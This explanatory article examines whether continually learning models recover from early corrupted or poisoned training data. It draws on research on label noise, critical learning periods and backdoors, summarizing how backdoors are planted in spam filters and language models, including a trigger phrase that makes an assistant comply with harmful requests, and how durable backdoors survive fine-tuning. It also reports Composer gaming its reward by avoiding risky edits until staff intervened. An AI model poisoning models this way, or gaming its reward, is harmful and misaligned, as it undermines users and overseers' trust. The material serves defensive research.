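# Can a continually learning model recover from early corrupted updates on its own?

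## What continual learning, corruption and recovery mean

In continual learning, a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, keep changing as new data arrive. The more common practice is to train a model once on a fixed dataset and then freeze its weights. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) notes that many deployed language models keep their base weights fixed after training. Continual learning keeps a model from going out of date as a frozen one does, but a batch of bad data changes the weights by the same procedure as a batch of good data. When the bad batch comes early in the model's life, many later updates follow it, and they might repair the damage without anyone stepping in. Whether they do depends partly on what "repair" and "without anyone stepping in" mean, and researchers use both loosely.

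### How the weights change

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and measures how wrong the model's outputs are on them, a quantity called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. Finally it moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

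$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the current batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. A corrupted update is the same step with wrong, skewed or poisoned data in $B_t$. The formula has no term for earlier batches, so they affect the next step only through $\theta_t$. Later training therefore shrinks an old mistake only if later batches happen to push the weights in the opposite direction.

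With a fixed dataset, the training program shuffles the examples and usually goes through them several times, so a mislabelled example is always mixed with correct ones. In a stream, each batch contains whatever has arrived lately, and the program may use it only once. The model can therefore train on nothing but bad data for a while, even if bad data make up a tiny share of the total. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When a network trained on all ten classes together, corrupting the images in some classes did not reduce accuracy on the others. When the same classes came as one task in a sequence of five, the corruption lowered accuracy on classes from both earlier and later tasks. This was a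 demanding setting because the networks stored no old examples, but the difference shows why results from ordinary training cannot be assumed to hold for continual learning.

Some large commercial systems update their weights from a stream of new data. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommender behind part of Yandex Music, a streaming service. A training program learns from plays, skips and likes, and sends new weights to the live service every 10 minutes. The median delay between a listener's action and a live model trained on it is 45 minutes. *TAGR* (2026) describes Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves more than 400 million people a day and also trains continually on its request logs.

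Composer, a model that writes and edits computer code, had a slower cycle in March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that their company, Cursor, turned users' reactions into reward signals, adjusted all the weights accordingly, tested the new version and released it, as often as every five hours. (Cursor's coding tool has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported.)

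An operator worried about bad data could retrain the model from scratch at intervals, but this is not always practical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations. The machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible.

Here, only changes to a model's weights count as continual learning. An assistant built on a frozen language model can also "learn" by writing notes to a file and reading them later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this external memory with fine-tuning, which alters the weights. A false note can do harm, but someone can find and delete it. Memories held in weights, according to *Learning to Remember* (2026), "are difficult to audit and delete", because no single entry corresponds to what the model learned.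 This makes it useful to know whether a model can recover on its own.

### A spam filter with a bad second week

Suppose an email provider launches a new spam filter and trains it every day on its users' mail, with their clicks on "spam" and "not spam" as labels. In the second week after launch, many of the labels are wrong. From the third week on, the labels are as reliable as users' clicks normally are, and the filter keeps training on ordinary mail for years.

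A software fault might have corrupted the labels at random, flipping one in ten regardless of the message. Suppose users mark a certain kind of message as spam 95% of the time. With one label in ten flipped, the share falls to 86%, still well above half. In general, flipping labels with probability $\rho$ changes a true share $q$ to $\rho + (1-2\rho)q$. As long as $\rho$ is below one half, the new share stays on the same side of one half as the old. A filter with plenty of such data therefore becomes less confident but still classifies messages the same way.

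Systematic skew does not average out this way. If a faulty rule marks every message containing the word "invoice" as spam, more data from that week only reinforces the error. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically, splitting an attacker's change to the data into a shift of the mean and a random part that averages zero. It also separates frequent attacks from infrequent ones, which affect only a fixed number of tasks however long the stream runs. The filter's single bad week fits the infrequent case.

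Poisoning is deliberate corruption. It can be random or skewed, but an attacker will usually want a skew, since random errors largely cancel. Pawlak and colleagues list three kinds of attack. An indiscriminate attack tries to make the model worse overall. A targeted attack changes its output for particular inputs, for instance by sending one competitor's newsletters to the spam folder. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The spammers might put an odd reference code, such as "KX-41", at the foot of their messages and report thousands of them as legitimate. If the attack works, the filter lets through mail that carries the code and treats all other mail normally. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Guo, Kumar and Tourani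 (2024) point out in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* that a backdoor is hard to notice because it leaves the model's general performance intact.

Deployed systems already face this risk. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Systems that learn from conversation are also vulnerable, and *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* describes a 2016 chatbot that learned from its users and was corrupt within a day.

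### Three senses of recovery

Behavioural recovery is the weakest sense of recovery, and means that the corrupted behaviour no longer appears in ordinary tests. For example, two years after the bad week, the provider runs a sample of recent mail through the filter and finds that invoices reach the inbox and loan offers do not.

Full recovery is a stricter standard, meaning that the model performs as well as its clean-history model on everything that matters, including what it learns later. A clean-history model is one trained in the same way but without the corrupted data. In this example, it would be a second filter that never received the false labels. The provider would rarely have one, though a researcher can make one. Lasting recovery means that the corrupted behaviour stays absent under further training and in unusual contexts.

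A very simple filter is enough to show how a model can pass an ordinary test and still lack lasting recovery. Let the filter keep one weight for each word or code. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the message is spam. With $y = 1$ for a message labelled spam and $y = 0$ for one labelled legitimate, the gradient step for the weight of word $w$ works out as

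$$\theta_w \leftarrow \theta_w - \eta\,(p - y)\,x_w$$

where $x_w$ is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. Take a loan offer with "KX-41" at its foot, which the filter rates as spam with probability 0.9 but which a false report labels legitimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, every word in the message loses 0.09, the code included. Thousands of such reports push the weights of "loan" and "KX-41" far down.

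In the clean weeks that follow, loan offers keep arriving, now with correct labels, and each one pushes the weight of "loan" back up. But the spammers have stopped using the code "KX-41", and nobody else ever used it. Its $x_w$ is therefore 0 for every message in the clean stream, and its weight does not change, however many clean weeks pass. A test on ordinary mail contains no such message either, so the filter passes, but it will let the spammers' mail through when they use the code again.

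Real filters are more complicated. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the weight of "KX-41" would slowly fade even if no message contained it. In a neural network, the same weights also help process many different inputs, so training on ordinary mail disturbs whatever the network learned about the code. This might erase the backdoor or leave it usable. The outcome cannot be worked out from the arithmetic of the simple filter, so finding it requires experiments on neural networks.

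A model can also fall short of full recovery if corruption leaves it less able to learn. Suppose the filter is a neural network, and that a new type of fraud appears two years later. The provider's filter and the clean-history filter have been equally accurate on ordinary mail for months, and both now receive the same examples of the fraud. After a week, the clean-history filter catches 95% of it and the provider's filter catches 80%, and the gap never quite closes. No test of the old behaviour would have revealed this damage from the bad week. The figures are invented, but researchers do look for this kind of failure.

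A filter can also achieve full recovery without lasting recovery, or the reverse, so an experiment that establishes one does not establish the other. A filter may learn new frauds as fast as its clean-history model but still let through frauds that contain "KX-41". Another may have lost every trace of the code but learn new frauds slowly.

### What "on its own" rules out

A model recovers on its own if it recovers while the ordinary data stream continues and nobody detects the fault, selects corrective data or changes the training settings. An automatic test that blocks a bad version from release counts as detection, even if no person is involved. Safeguards that were already filtering the data are part of the ordinary stream, as long as nobody adjusts them in response to a problem. For example, Yandex's recommender passes all its data through fraud and bot filters.

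Composer learned during training to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if left alone, but staff noticed the trend and changed the reward. The system improved without a break in training, which could pass for self-correction, but the model did not recover on its own.

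In many experiments described as "recovery", researchers follow the corrupted training with clean data that they picked by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) is an unusually thorough example. The researchers first trained a small language model to imitate worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after planting errors in some or all of the solutions. Average accuracy was 43.61% with clean solutions and 13.80% when every solution was corrupt. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward based on its answers. Accuracy rose to about 60%, and the average at each level of corruption was within half a percentage point of that of a model that had started from clean solutions.

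That result is striking and includes the right comparison, but the reinforcement learning used the full, uncorrupted set of problems and a different training method from the one that had introduced the errors. A developer whose ordinary procedure includes such a stage would get the benefit without planning for it. The spam filter has no such stage, because nobody gives it thousands of messages with verified labels and a new way of learning from them. Such experiments are encouraging because they show that a model can be repaired, but they leave open whether the ordinary training stream would have repaired it.

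### Where opinions divide

Much of the disagreement is about the effects of a few properties of networks. One is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. Engineers usually treat it as a defect, but it might also remove what the filter learned in its bad week. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into later training. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites work on language models in which replay preserved earlier abilities and leaving it out led to catastrophic forgetting. Replay and other methods that prevent forgetting may also preserve the corruption.

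Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data. If corrupted updates reduce plasticity, later clean data have less effect than they would have had on an undamaged network. Path dependence means that the final model depends on the order of the training data as well as their content. Without path dependence, a bad second week would harm the final filter no more than a bad week at any other time.

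The most hopeful view is that clean training removes the corruption, because later updates keep moving the weights towards values that fit the correct data. The opposing view is that early damage limits all later learning, so even long training on good data leaves the model worse than it would have been with a clean history. A third view is that the corruption stops showing in the model's behaviour but stays in the model, and a trigger or some further training can bring it back.

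## The case that later clean training removes the corruption

Old batches affect an update only through the current weights, so once the corrupted batches end, the model is simply one with unusual starting weights. Networks normally start with random weights and get nearly everything wrong, and training on good data makes them useful. If clean data can do that for a random network, it should also be able to do it for one that was corrupted early in training.

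### A learner with one weight

Suppose the whole model is a single weight $\theta$ whose correct value is 0, and that the loss on an example with label $y$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The gradient is then $\theta - y$, and each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(\theta - y) = (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,y$$

Each step keeps a fraction $1-\eta$ of the old weight and adds a fraction $\eta$ of the new label. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and ten corrupted examples arrive, all labeled 1. The weight's distance to 1 shrinks by a tenth at each step, so after ten steps the weight is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

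Then clean examples arrive, with the label 0. The update becomes $\theta \leftarrow 0.9\,\theta$, and the error after $n$ clean steps is $0.65 \times 0.9^n$. The error halves about every seven steps. It is about 0.06 after 22 clean steps and below 0.01 after 40. A longer spell of corruption hardly delays recovery, because the weight can never pass 1. Even after a million bad examples, 44 clean steps bring the error below 0.01, compared with 40 after ten bad examples.

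Real labels are noisy, so a learner with a fixed learning rate never settles exactly on 0. However, the noise does not affect the comparison with a clean-history model. If both models train on the same later examples, the labels cancel when we subtract one update from the other, and the gap $d$ between the two weights follows $d \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,d$. The corrupted model therefore converges to the clean-history model. This recovery is complete because each model consists only of its weight. The two models will also learn anything new in the same way, and no corruption remains for a trigger to bring back.

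*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) proves a similar result for models with any number of weights, on the condition that the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has the shape of a single bowl that curves upward in every direction at no less than some minimum rate $c$. With a small enough fixed learning rate and gradients that are right on average, the expected loss after $k$ steps satisfies

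$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k) - L^*] \le N + (1-\eta c)^{k-1}\,\bigl(L(\theta_1) - L^* - N\bigr)$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $N$ is a floor due to the noise in the batches. If step 1 is the first clean step, the corruption enters only through the starting loss $L(\theta_1)$, and the factor in front of it shrinks exponentially.

### When the learning rate shrinks

Many training programs lower the learning rate over time because smaller steps reduce the effect of noise. If the rates in the clean phase are $\eta_1, \eta_2, \ldots$, the fraction of the starting error that remains after $n$ steps is the product $(1-\eta_1)(1-\eta_2)\cdots(1-\eta_n)$. Whether this product approaches zero as $n$ grows depends on how fast the rates fall.

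If the learning rate at the $t$-th example is $1/t$, counting from the start of training, the weight is a running average of all the labels so far. Ten bad examples then leave an error of $10/n$ after $n$ examples, which is 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 1,000. The error still goes to zero, but each tenfold reduction needs ten times as much data. At the fixed rate of 0.1, the same 90 clean examples that bring the running average's error down to 0.1 would leave an error of about 0.00005.

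Now suppose the rate is 0.1 at the first clean step and shrinks by a tenth at every step after that, to 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The product levels off at about 0.36, so about 36% of the error present at the start of clean training is permanent. A weight that was 0.65 at that point ends near 0.23, however much clean data follows.

For rates between 0 and 1, the product goes to zero exactly when the rates sum to infinity. An infinite sum is enough because $1-\eta$ is never more than $e^{-\eta}$, so the product is at most $e^{-(\eta_1 + \cdots + \eta_n)}$. The rates $1/t$ have an infinite sum, although it grows slowly. The rates that shrink by a tenth at each step add up to only 1, and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, close to the 36% above. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* traces this condition to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who also required the squares of the rates to have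 a finite sum, so that the noise dies away.

A model trained once on a fixed dataset often lacks the learning rate it needs to recover from early corruption, since its schedule typically lowers the rate close to zero before training stops. A continually learning model has to keep its learning rate high enough to learn from new data. A low learning rate is therefore least likely to prevent recovery in the setting where early corruption is most worrying.

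### From one weight to a language model

Most developers of large language models train them with AdamW, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use the fact that AdamW's final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates. With weight decay $\lambda$ and $T$ steps in total, update $i$ has the coefficient

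$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j\lambda)$$

This is the product from the one-weight learner, with $\eta\lambda$ in place of $\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.9999 per step, so about 5% of an update's direct contribution remains after 30,000 further steps.

The coefficient covers only the direct contribution. A bad update also changes the weights used to compute every later gradient, and these indirect effects could in principle outlast the direct contribution. Bergsma and colleagues therefore ran finished models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, on their own training batches in the original order. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen. The early batches had lost their influence sooner than the coefficients alone would predict, apparently because the rest of the network had since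 changed.

The same study gives an example of good data arriving when the learning rate was too low. Meta added mathematics problems at the end of training its Llama 3 models, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that this phase lasted about three steps for the larger model, as the learning rate fell toward zero. Clean data arriving that late could not have repaired earlier corruption either.

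Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how long a single document's effect on a model lasts. They swapped 7,814 documents into the data for one stage of training OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and repeated that stage, which covered 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The original model, trained on otherwise identical data in the same order, served as the comparison. The inserted documents were not corrupt, but a study of corruption would need the same design.

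After reading a document once, the model assigned it a slightly higher probability than a matched document left out of training. This advantage fell to 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, to 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The first measurement came on average 495 updates after the model read the document, so the true peaks were higher and the true percentages lower.

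The learning rate in this run fell steadily to zero, so early documents affected the model more at first, but more of their effect then faded. Documents from the first 4,000 updates kept 21% of their peak effect, while those from after update 20,000 kept 82% of a peak about a quarter as high. These differences nearly cancelled, so the model showed about the same trace of both groups at the end. Similarly, every example in a running average ends up with weight $1/n$, regardless of when it was added. In a run like this one, then, a bad document doesn't have more lasting influence because it came early, but it can still do harm.

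Other studies also found that models forget earlier training data. *Hubble* (2025), which built a set of language models for studying memorization, inserted some texts 256 times during training. The models' memory of these texts rose until the last insertion and then decayed, and texts inserted only early in training left less behind than texts inserted late. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary image, speech and language models forget old examples, but also showed that in the worst case a model can memorize data forever.

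Plain errors may fade fastest. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) summarises an experiment by Maini and colleagues in which networks that kept training on new data quickly forgot noisy examples, such as those with wrong labels, but were slow to forget examples that were merely unusual. That is encouraging for the spam filter if its bad week consisted of random label errors. The code "KX-41" is more like an unusual example, so it may fade more slowly.

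However, after the 50-billion-token stage, Banaei and colleagues put both models through OLMo's full post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 89% of the documents' average effect survived. So even a lot of later training does not necessarily overwrite the effects of earlier training of a different kind.

### Backdoors in language models that kept training

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether clean training removes deliberate corruption. They ran tests in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict ordinary text, and in fine-tuning, when it learns from a smaller set of example conversations. The results differed between the two stages.

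In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant that refuses harmful requests. The backdoor made it comply whenever a phrase of three Latin-sounding words followed the request. In one version, all the poisoned examples came at the start, mixed with harmful requests that the model correctly refused, and only harmless instructions came afterward. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

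This is the best experimental support for recovery without intervention. The later data contained no trigger and no harmful requests, so none of it directly contradicted the backdoor. In the simple spam filter, such data would have left the weight of "KX-41" unchanged, but here the backdoor faded, presumably because harmless instructions use the same weights. However, removing the backdoor took far more data than installing it. About 100 poisoned examples were enough for a very effective attack when they came at the end of fine-tuning.

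The order of the data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The one-weight learner would show the opposite, because with a fixed learning rate it always retains more from late examples than from early ones. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end when the model had first been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples instead of 10,000. Souly and colleagues infer that the harmless fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn without fully erasing one that was already there. They call this path dependence and say they have no good explanation for it.

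Another of their results fits the simple learner well. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisoning at the end was much less effective because the last steps were so small.

In pretraining, clean data helped much less. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered poisoned documents through the data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Diluting the poison with more clean text therefore gave no visible protection.

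One experiment tested what happens after poisoning stops, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Pretraining resumed from the halfway point with three different poisoned mixtures until the attack worked almost every time, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a different speed for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

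In another test, the poison came in five batches near the end of pretraining, and about 1,000 clean steps followed. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, dropping about as much between clean steps 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. The one-weight learner's error, in contrast, shrinks by the same proportion at every step. The learning rate was at its lowest here, which may explain some of the slowness. Just after the poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor, but clean training soon stopped this. The remaining backdoor was more precise and so harder to discover.

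The two sets of experiments used different models, backdoors and learning rates, so they do not establish that pretraining itself makes a backdoor last longer. But the near-zero result comes from fine-tuning, and it would be a mistake to apply it to poison that entered during pretraining.

Souly and colleagues also tried data aimed at the unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to plant the German backdoor, then trained it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 the attack success rate was below 30%, though not zero. A similar stage with 2,000 examples reduced the poisoned Pythia model's attack success rate almost to zero. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, but whoever chose them had to know that unwanted German was the problem, so the model did not recover on its own.

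A developer's standard post-training might still remove corruption unintentionally, and for one kind of corruption it partly does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data included planted public comments favouring one of two rivals. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

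Backdoors can be much more persistent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested one in a 4-billion-parameter model after each of three stages of post-training, counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts produced the planted output. The success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The attack was also stronger in larger models, whereas the propaganda faded more in them. One possible reason for the difference is that a bias affects answers to ordinary questions, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

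### Forgetting as a cure

By 2022, researchers were using catastrophic forgetting to remove backdoors, mostly from image classifiers. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, continued training poisoned models on clean images. In a network that a user was adapting to a new set of images, one pass through the data cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 12.7%.

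BadNets, a classic attack that adds a small visible pattern to some training images, lasted longer in another model, where 100 passes of clean training reduced its success rate from 94.5% to 22.1%. When the researchers repeatedly raised the learning rate to a high value and lowered it again, three passes reduced the success rate to 9.6%. This matches the one-weight learner, whose remaining error depends on the learning rates as well as the number of clean examples.

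*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism by which clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier poisoned with BadNets on clean data, then tested a series of weighted averages of the weights before and after fine-tuning. From the poisoned weights to the fine-tuned ones, accuracy on clean images stayed level while the attack success rate fell almost to zero. Many settings of the weights therefore do equally well on clean images, but the trigger works in only some of them, which the researchers call the backdoor region. On this account, fine-tuning pushes the weights out of that region, and the clean data need not contain the trigger as long as they move the weights far enough.

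Later clean updates often do not remove the corruption. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective Amnesia* that a well-trained model already gets its clean data right, so the loss is small and further training barely changes the weights. The spam filter's updates are also small when its predictions are already right, because their size depends on $p - y$. For a spam message that the filter rates at 0.99 and users correctly label as spam, $p - y$ is −0.01.

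To remove the backdoor, they first trained the model briefly on clean images with random wrong labels, which made it forget both its proper task and the backdoor. They then retrained it on correct labels, and only the proper task came back. In a test with 1,000 images, accuracy and attack success both fell towards zero as the share of wrong labels rose, and attack success fell slightly faster. The method works, but no ordinary data stream would include a phase of random wrong labels followed by correct ones.

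*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning left most of the tested backdoors in place, even with all the available clean data. The exception was BadNets, the attack that Pham and colleagues used for their weighted averages, so they may have explained an unusually easy case. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar split in language models, where clean fine-tuning almost completely removed simple backdoors but not those that attackers had optimised to last.

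Pham and colleagues also built durable backdoors, by simulating clean fine-tuning during the attack until the model's weights were deep inside the region where the backdoor works. This attack requires control of the training process, which a spammer who can only send false reports does not have.

Sha and colleagues reduced the success rate of a BadNets backdoor to 7.3%, then poisoned the model again with the same attack. The success rate returned to 93.5% within two passes through the data, whereas a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven to reach a similar level. The cured model's behaviour had recovered, but it was not equivalent to a model that had never been poisoned.

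### What the argument has to assume

The one-weight learner recovers because every clean example pulls its only weight towards 0. The same argument applies to a network only if later data move the corrupted weights, either directly or because ordinary inputs use the same weights, and the learning rate is high enough for those movements to add up. The later data must also be clean. A model that influences what its users click on, or that trains on its own output, may keep putting the old error back into its training data.

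The assumption of a single best solution is harder to defend. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* gives a much weaker guarantee for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. With suitable learning rates, the gradient tends towards zero on average, so the weights approach some flat place on the loss surface, but the theorem does not establish which one.

A different one-weight learner can recover its low loss on clean data without returning to its original weight. Let the loss on clean data be $\tfrac{1}{4}(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, which has two equally good minima, at −1 and at 1. Suppose the weight is at −1 when a few corrupted updates push it to 0.2. Clean training then takes it to 1, where the loss is as low as before, and more clean data will never bring it back to −1. If the two solutions differ in how they respond to a trigger, or in how well they learn the next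 task, the corruption has had a permanent effect.

The argument also depends on corruption leaving plasticity intact. In the first learner, each clean step removes a tenth of the error whether or not the learner trained on the ten bad examples, but in a network, clean steps may be less effective after corruption.

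## The case that early corruption permanently limits later learning

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether good data can make up for early training on bad data. They took the idea from biology. A child whose cataracts are removed too late may never see sharply, because vision develops during a limited early stage. To imitate cataracts, the researchers blurred every image for the first part of a network's training and then switched to sharp images.

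The networks learned to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Training began with blurred copies, made by shrinking each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again, which removed the fine detail but left rough shapes and colours. This blurred phase varied in length, but every network then trained on sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the dataset).

Achille and colleagues trained a network on blurred images before switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than one trained only on sharp images, with up to three times as many errors. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points. It did the most harm when it fell around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it came late. The researchers call this sensitive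 stage a critical learning period.

### Which corruption does lasting harm

Some drastic changes to the early data did no lasting harm. When the researchers turned the images upside down or swapped the labels, so that every cat was labeled a truck, for example, the network soon returned to normal accuracy after they corrected the data. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them.

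Achille and colleagues attribute this to what the network has to learn in each case. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures, and swapped labels change only which name goes with which pattern, so the network can keep most of what it has learned and adjust the rest. Blurred photographs contain useful information but no fine detail, so the network learns to classify without that detail. After a long period of training on blurred photographs, its first layer responded only to smooth patterns and never developed the sharper detectors that a normal network has.

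To see where in the network this happened, the researchers measured Fisher information. If a small change $\delta w$ to the weights alters the network's output probabilities, the size of the alteration is roughly proportional to

$$\delta w^{\top} F\, \delta w$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. A weight with high Fisher information strongly affects the output, while one with low information hardly matters. In normal training, the total rose steeply at first and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slowly. The network was most sensitive to blur when the total was high.

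A network trained only on sharp images relied mainly on its middle layers. One trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied on its upper layers, and this hardly changed during later training on sharp images. When the blur ended earlier, the network partly reorganised. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network forms its strong connections early and afterwards learns mostly within that arrangement. The measurements fit this account but are correlational, and the researchers did not alter the Fisher information to see whether the critical period moved.

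The spam filter's bad week would probably cause this kind of damage only in unusual cases. False labels on intact messages resemble the swapped labels, since the filter can still learn from the full text. A fault that cut every message to its first line would be closer to the blur. Even then, one bad week is a far smaller share of the filter's training than 40 epochs out of 200.

Networks recover less easily from random labels than from swapped ones because they can fit random labels only by memorizing each example. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained networks for 30,000 updates on images with random labels, then for 120,000 updates mostly on correct labels. By the end, small networks had largely stopped reproducing the random labels but were still less accurate than networks that had started on correct labels. Large networks were almost unaffected.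 However, every fourth update in the second phase used a new set of random labels, so the corruption never stopped entirely.

### Why depth matters

Achille and colleagues found that adding layers made the effect of blur worse. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) offers a mathematical explanation. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no other operation in between. A single matrix could do the same calculation, but the network learns differently when the calculation is split across several.

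The task was to fill in missing entries in a table, as a recommender does when it predicts users' ratings of films they have not seen. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, for example one that separates people who love action films from everyone else. Each pattern's strength is its singular value, and the number of patterns with non-zero strength is the table's rank. A low-rank table is easier to complete because a few patterns determine all the entries.

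For a network with $D$ layers that starts from small weights, the strength $\sigma_r$ of pattern $r$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -D\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/D}\,g_r$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that strength. With one layer, the exponent is zero and current strength makes no difference. With two layers, a pattern of strength 1 changes 100 times as fast as one of strength 0.01 under the same gradient, and with three layers about 460 times as fast. Strong patterns therefore grow quickly while weak ones barely move. A deep network that starts from small weights tends to find a few strong patterns and stop there, which is usually the right answer for a low-rank table.

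Early training on the wrong table undermines this advantage. Kleinman and colleagues first trained networks on a table of rank 10, then on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a different table of rank 5. After a long first phase, the network already had ten strong patterns. It could combine them to fit the 2,000 visible entries without removing the extra ones, and its predictions for the hidden entries were worse. The harm was greater with three layers than with two. The one-layer network showed no harm, but only because it never learned to predict hidden entries.

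When the researchers showed the network 4,000 entries of both tables, the lasting harm disappeared. With few entries, many tables fit equally well, and the network settles on one near its starting point. More entries rule out the wrong tables. A continual learner keeps receiving clean data, so it may also recover, provided that the new data add information instead of repeating what the model already fits.

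The order of training can also have a lasting effect that does not show in accuracy. In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues built a network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, and temporarily stopped one from learning. When they did this early in training, the other pathway learned every feature and kept them all, but when they did it late, the two pathways shared the features as usual. The network's overall outputs were the same in both cases.

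### Resetting the learning rate

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the claim of permanent damage. Pawlak repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18, one of the networks in the original study, and found the same loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. A comparison network trained on sharp images for the same total number of epochs did not lose accuracy, so longer training alone could not explain the loss.

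Pawlak then changed only the learning rate, raising it back to its initial value at the end of the blurred phase. After the same 160 epochs of sharp images, the network was almost as accurate as one that had never seen a blurred image. Higher restart values gave better results, while restarting below the rate the network had already reached widened the accuracy gap.

The original learning-rate schedule explains much of this. The rate began at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch, so it was below 0.005 after 100 epochs of blurred images. The learning rates of the next 160 epochs added up to less than two epochs at the initial rate, compared with 33 for a network that saw sharp images from the start. The one-weight learner was limited in the same way when its rate shrank by a tenth at each step.

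Achille and colleagues anticipated this objection. They also found a critical period when they held the learning rate constant, and argued that a falling rate could not be the cause. Their result does rule out the falling rate as the whole explanation. But the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, and may have been too low throughout for the network to undo what it had learned.

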